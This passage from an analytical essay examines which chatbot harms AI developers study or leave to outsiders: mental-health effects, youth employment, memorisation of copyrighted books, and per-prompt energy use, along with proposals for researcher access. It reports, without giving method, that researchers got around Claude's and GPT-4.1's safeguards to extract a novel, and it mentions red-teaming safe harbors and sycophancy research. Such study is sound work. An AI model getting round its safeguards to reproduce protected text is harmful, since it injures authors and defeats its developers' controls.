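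Pressure explains less about Anthropic, which had attracted far less attention over its users' mental health. In June 2025, before the suit against OpenAI, the company had named delusions as a subject for separate study. Mrinank Sharma, who led the January 2026 paper, had published research on sycophancy in 2023. His long-standing interest and the company's willingness to let him use its data may be enough to explain the paper.

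The research that followed the lawsuit was mostly about how the model responds. Evidence that ChatGPT handles suicidal users better than it did may help OpenAI's defence, while a study of whether ChatGPT causes harm could be used against the company. No public document shows that OpenAI chose its research for this reason, and a conscientious company would also fix dangerous responses first. Under Frickel and colleagues' definition, research on emotional harm from chatbots is no longer ignored but is still incomplete, and the main gap is whether chatbots cause that harm.

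### Can outsiders check the results?

Independent researchers can fill some of the gaps. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues included the kind of comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, week-long experiment, people felt less lonely after using the companion.

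De Freitas and colleagues measured short-term relief, so their result is compatible with the finding that heavy users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier. A chatbot could make somebody feel better every evening while gradually taking the place of their friends. Their work still shows that researchers can include a comparison group without a developer's help. Outsiders have more trouble finding large numbers of very heavy users and seeing what those people say to the chatbot, and these are the things developers could most easily provide.

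Outsiders could check some of the developers' work but not most of it. In the trial, MIT researchers received the participants' conversations after OpenAI removed personal details. The team had registered its questions in advance, which makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing the results. OpenAI analysed the 3 million ordinary conversations by itself. It published its classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can apply them to chats that volunteers donate, but they can't confirm what OpenAI found in its own logs.

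The situation is similar at Anthropic. The company published the definitions and instructions behind its first study, along with the exact sample size of 4,459,238 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also released their instructions for *Who's in Charge?*, and two of the four authors were based outside the company. The paper later appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, so reviewers will have had a chance to question the method, but they could not have rerun it on the same conversations.

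The crisis estimates are the hardest to check. OpenAI described its categories in general terms and involved more than 170 clinicians in the wider project, but nobody outside the company can test whether its 0.07% estimate should be 0.03% or 0.2%. Critics therefore have to argue from the company's own numbers. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, does this in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

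Privacy is a serious reason not to share users' conversations, since people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Developers could still publish their detectors' error rates, repeat the same count every quarter, or run an outside researcher's test on their own servers and release only the totals.

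## Independent studies of jobs, copied text and energy use

Outsiders can study some questions about AI without a developer's chat logs, although they can't count its troubled users that way. Payroll companies know who has a job, anyone can download an open model and test how much of a book it has memorised, and power companies know how much electricity a data centre draws. The answers could cost developers money through restrictions on AI at work, copyright damages or limits on new data centres. If developers leave gaps in these subjects, outsiders have a reasonable chance of filling them.

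### Jobs

Developers publish a lot of research about work, but most of it measures how people use their models or what the models can do. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by task and by the occupation that usually does that task. In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex the tasks were, how much Claude decided for itself and how often it succeeded. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests what models can do on 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, experienced professionals compared models' results with human work without knowing which was which. The best model, made by Anthropic, matched or beat the human work on nearly half of them.

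Neither kind of study can show whether anyone lost a job or failed to get one. A lawyer who uses Claude to review contracts may be getting through more work or doing without a trainee, and the log looks the same either way.

The best-known outside evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and split them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable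 gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9% in this sample, because growth in less exposed work offset most of the loss in more exposed work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, which began rising eight months before ChatGPT's release. Google sells AI, so it benefits when suspicion falls on another cause, much as Coca-Cola benefited from research on exercise. The explanation could still be right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it. After they allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups went from 17.9 points to 17.8. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing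 industries, so it may understate the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

Education is a more serious problem. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have learned less during the pandemic, and allowing for the share of graduates halves the gap. Language models are also good at what people learn from textbooks, however, so this adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect along with the rival cause. The figure therefore depends heavily on the comparison:

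| Comparison for workers aged 22–25 | Gap in employment |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups against the other three, 2022–2026 | 19% |
| Most exposed group against least exposed, 2022–2026 | 18 points |
| The same, allowing for education | 9 points |
| The same, allowing for education, interest rates and remote work | 8 points, not statistically significant |
| Most exposed against least exposed, 2022–2024, ADP data | 13 points |
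| The same, in a national census survey | 2 points, not statistically significant |

The last two rows worry me most, because ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The timing is more favourable to the AI explanation. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic but were back to roughly their earlier position by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

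Outside researchers needed developers' help to do this work. OpenAI researchers helped create the main ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, although five other rankings give similar results. Anthropic released data that separate conversations in which Claude does a task from those in which it assists someone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to find that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, but not where they used it as an assistant. They call this their most direct evidence of how AI might be responsible. The finding depends on Claude's own classification of the conversations, which they could not check against the original conversations.

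Anthropic's economists have also looked for job losses. In March 2026 they reported "limited evidence that AI has affected employment to date", but according to People Matters, their paper estimated that young workers' rate of finding jobs in highly exposed occupations had dropped by about 14%. TechInformed notes that Anthropic soon corrected a chart on which it had swapped the labels for the most exposed and unexposed workers.

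In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior staff were making up a smaller share of the company's technical hires. The share fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. About a third of the machine learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI.

Anthropic published *Working with AI* (2026) a month later, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two of the companies had eliminated a role and laid somebody off because of automation, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, however, reports that about 11% had reduced their hiring rates. The two figures may measure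 different things, since a growing company can hire more people than last year but fewer than it would have without AI.

The interviews also found that nine companies had cut contractors, many of them abroad, including one financial firm that had dropped well over a hundred. ADP's records would miss these cuts because the contractors would not appear on an American payroll. But TechRadar points out that the study left out companies that had stopped using Claude. Anthropic's surveys have a similar limitation. Its June 2026 survey linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their activity but excluded infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Anthropic (2026) found that those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their careers, but this is not evidence about the prospects of graduates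 who have not been hired.

By the four checks, research on AI and jobs isn't neglected. People outside the companies want it, it is feasible, and both developers and independent researchers are doing it. Developers' interests are also less clear than they first seem. A report that AI lets a company grow without hiring is bad news for graduates, but it could help sell Claude to employers. It could also encourage politicians to tax or restrict AI, and fear of bad publicity would fit the complaints of the economists who left OpenAI.

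The gap is in combining the two kinds of evidence. Several recent papers compare companies that adopt AI with companies that do not, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that poor measurement of adoption weakens these comparisons. A developer knows which companies pay for its model, when they started and how heavily they use it. If the developer matched these records to payrolls, researchers could see whether hiring changed after adoption. This would not prove that AI caused the change, because a company already planning to shrink may be more likely to buy AI, but it would be much better than guessing from job titles.

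### Copied text

Language models sometimes store passages from their training text well enough to reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorisation. If a model contains a copy of a novel, the developer may be liable to the author even if no customer ever sees the copy. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that an image model made by Stability AI was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, but a week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

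Developers' own researchers did much of the early work on memorisation. In 2021 a team that included staff from Google, OpenAI and Apple recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Google reported in 2022 that the largest version of its PaLM model could reproduce 2.4% of a sample of its training passages. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Rivalry helped in the 2023 study, because DeepMind had no commercial reason to protect ChatGPT. It also helped when dairy and sugar companies funded research on each other's products.

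Companies have since become less forthcoming about their main products. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of how it had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. In January 2024, after the *New York Times* sued it, OpenAI called the copying of articles "a rare bug" that it was working to eliminate, but it did not publish a rate. Google continued to report memorisation rates for its Gemma models, but anyone can download these, so outsiders could have measured much of this themselves.

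Outsiders have done the most detailed work on how much text models memorise from books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models that Meta and others had released for download. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short passages, of perhaps 35 to 40 words, at least half the time. In a later version of the paper, they reported getting the model to produce almost the entire book. But it had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, and they found that even the largest models had not memorised most books.

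Kadrey was one of the authors suing Meta, so the difference mattered in court. In June 2025 the judge in that case noted that nobody had been able to get Llama to produce more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books. This was consistent with the Harry Potter result, because Harry Potter was not among those books.

Honest descriptions of memorisation can therefore differ widely depending on which text is tested. A developer that samples its training text at random will report a low rate, because most documents appear only once or a few times and models memorise repeated text more readily. A researcher who picks a famous novel will report a high one. Lawyers for a particular author care only about that author's books. Google's 2.4% is not evidence against the 42%, and a bestselling novelist could learn very little from an average of either sort about how much of their own work a model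 has memorised.

Commercial models are harder to test because they have safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested models from four companies in *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. GPT-4.1 may have stored less of the book or been better at refusing to continue, and a test from outside can't distinguish between these explanations. All four models are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to their successors.

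Copied text passes all four checks more clearly than jobs do. Authors and publishers have asked for the research, university teams have shown that it can be done, and a result unfavourable to a developer could greatly help the other side in a lawsuit. Developers have an advantage because they can test a model without its safeguards and compare the output with everything it was trained on. They have probably done some of this, since it would be hard to build filters against copying without measuring it. If so, the public mostly lacks published results, which would be suppression rather than undone research. Unpublished research and research that was never done would look the same in Strauss and colleagues' count of papers.

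### Energy use

In August 2025 Google published the most detailed account that a large developer had given of its chatbot's energy use. Elsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, estimated that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. That figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google deserves some credit for choosing the higher figure.

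Other choices made the company's energy use look lower. The estimate covers text prompts, not images or video, and leaves out the energy used to train the model. A median also doesn't reflect how much energy the largest tasks use. If 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten are long research or coding jobs that use 30 each, the median is still 0.24, but the average is about 3.2, more than 13 times as much. The electricity bill depends on the average.

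Google did not publish the number of prompts, so nobody can calculate their total energy use from its figure for the median prompt. A billion median prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, while Google reported that its data centres used 30.8 terawatt-hours in 2024. Text prompts may be a small part of Google's electricity use, or the median may be a poor guide to the total, and I suspect both are true.

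Google also said that the median prompt's energy use had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. By the same method, the figure in 2024 would have been about 8 watt-hours. At the time, critics were being told that the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries's outside estimate from 2023, 2.9 watt-hours for ChatGPT, was far too high. The two figures describe different products, but Google published its figure only after energy use had fallen.

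Estimates of carbon and water use depend even more on what is included. Google's estimate of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt credits the company for clean electricity it has bought elsewhere. At the American grid's average emissions, generating 0.24 watt-hours would emit about 0.09 grams. Google's estimate of 0.26 millilitres of water covers cooling at its data centres, but not the water that power stations use. In July 2025 the French developer Mistral published a broader assessment, prepared with outside consultants, that put a page-long answer at 1.14 grams of carbon and 45 millilitres of water. Mistral's water figure is more than 170 times Google's. Differences in models and answer length explain some of the gap, but probably much less than the difference in what each company counted.

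Sam Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog post that OpenAI's "average query" uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain the method or define a query. Outsiders can only compare the figure with their own estimates. In February 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that a typical question to GPT-4o used about 0.3 watt-hours, but that one with a very long document attached could use about 40 watt-hours.

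| Estimate | What it covers | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | ChatGPT, from assumed numbers of servers and requests | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Typical question to GPT-4o | about 0.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Question with a very long document | about 40 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Average query", no method given | 0.34 |
| Google, 2025 | Median text prompt, AI chips only | 0.10 |
| Google, 2025 | The same, with supporting equipment and cooling | 0.24 |

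Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable figure, but it has measured how many tokens conversations use. Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and energy use rises roughly with their number. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared the tokens that conversations used with the wages of the occupations whose tasks they involved. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Anthropic gave these figures only as multiples of the median, so outsiders can't convert them into electricity use. Anthropic presumably could, by combining its token counts with data on its hardware.

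Researchers can estimate the total electricity use of data centres without developers' help. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Such estimates draw on equipment sales, company reports and grid data. They are less useful for working out AI's share of the total, or for predicting demand when one long task can use a hundred times as much energy as a short question.

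Judged by the four checks, the energy research is partly done. Governments and people living near data centres want it, Google has shown that it is feasible, and only developers have the full records. Developers have an interest in publishing a low figure for energy use per prompt, which is easier than suppressing a high one if the company can decide what counts as a prompt.

### Proposals for access

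The dividing line runs through each subject rather than between them:

| Subject | Outsiders can answer from public or independently held data | Outsiders need the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Whether employment differs between exposed and unexposed occupations | Whether a company's hiring changes as it uses AI more |
| Copied text | What open models have memorised, and what commercial ones will reproduce | What commercial models have stored behind their safeguards, and why |
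| Energy | Total use by data centres, and the cost of running open models | The average cost of a task on a commercial service, and the number of tasks |

In their 2025 paper, Strauss and colleagues proposed tiered access to such records. Developers with high-risk products would provide a secure feed of event logs, altered to protect individuals, along with traces of the system's operation and details of each model version. Verified academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Because the feed would link behaviour to model versions, an outsider could have checked whether signs of mania among users changed after an update.

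Limited samples would make rare harms hard to study. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of 100,000 users would contain about 70 of them, and noise added for privacy could hide a change in a group that small. Academics would choose their own questions, but they could study only what the developer had decided to record.

Strauss and colleagues also want legal protection for companies that share data and researchers who examine it. They compare the scheme to the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions. But the law forbids banks from revealing that those reports exist, so a system copied from this one would inform regulators and not the public. No developer appears to have adopted the proposal. Anthropic now releases more detailed usage data, but as monthly totals in categories that it designs.

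European law goes further for social networks and search engines. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. National regulators judge the requests, so the companies don't choose what gets studied. The law predates ChatGPT, and how much of a chatbot it covers depends partly on whether regulators treat the chatbot as a search engine.

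A second proposal would protect outside researchers who test AI products. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter. Company terms often forbid customers to bypass safeguards, but some tests for copied text require doing so. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms rather than that law.

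Legal protection would leave the choice of question entirely to testers. It would help them study copying, bias or flattery, which show up in a model's answers, but not energy use or hiring, because testers can't find out how much electricity a developer uses or who its customers are by questioning its chatbot.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an outside auditor but is not legally enforceable.

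Embedded evaluators could get more than the three days that Apollo Research had with Astra, and could see models that no customer has used. But Amodei proposed them as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so they will probably look for the same dangers that the safety frameworks cover. An evaluator assigned to sabotage or cyberattacks has little reason to ask how many trainees Claude replaced. Whether evaluators study such questions depends on the contract, and above all on whether they may choose a subject that the company has not suggested. If they may also read research proposals that managers turned down, they could find studies that were never started, which neither usage data nor outside testing would reveal.
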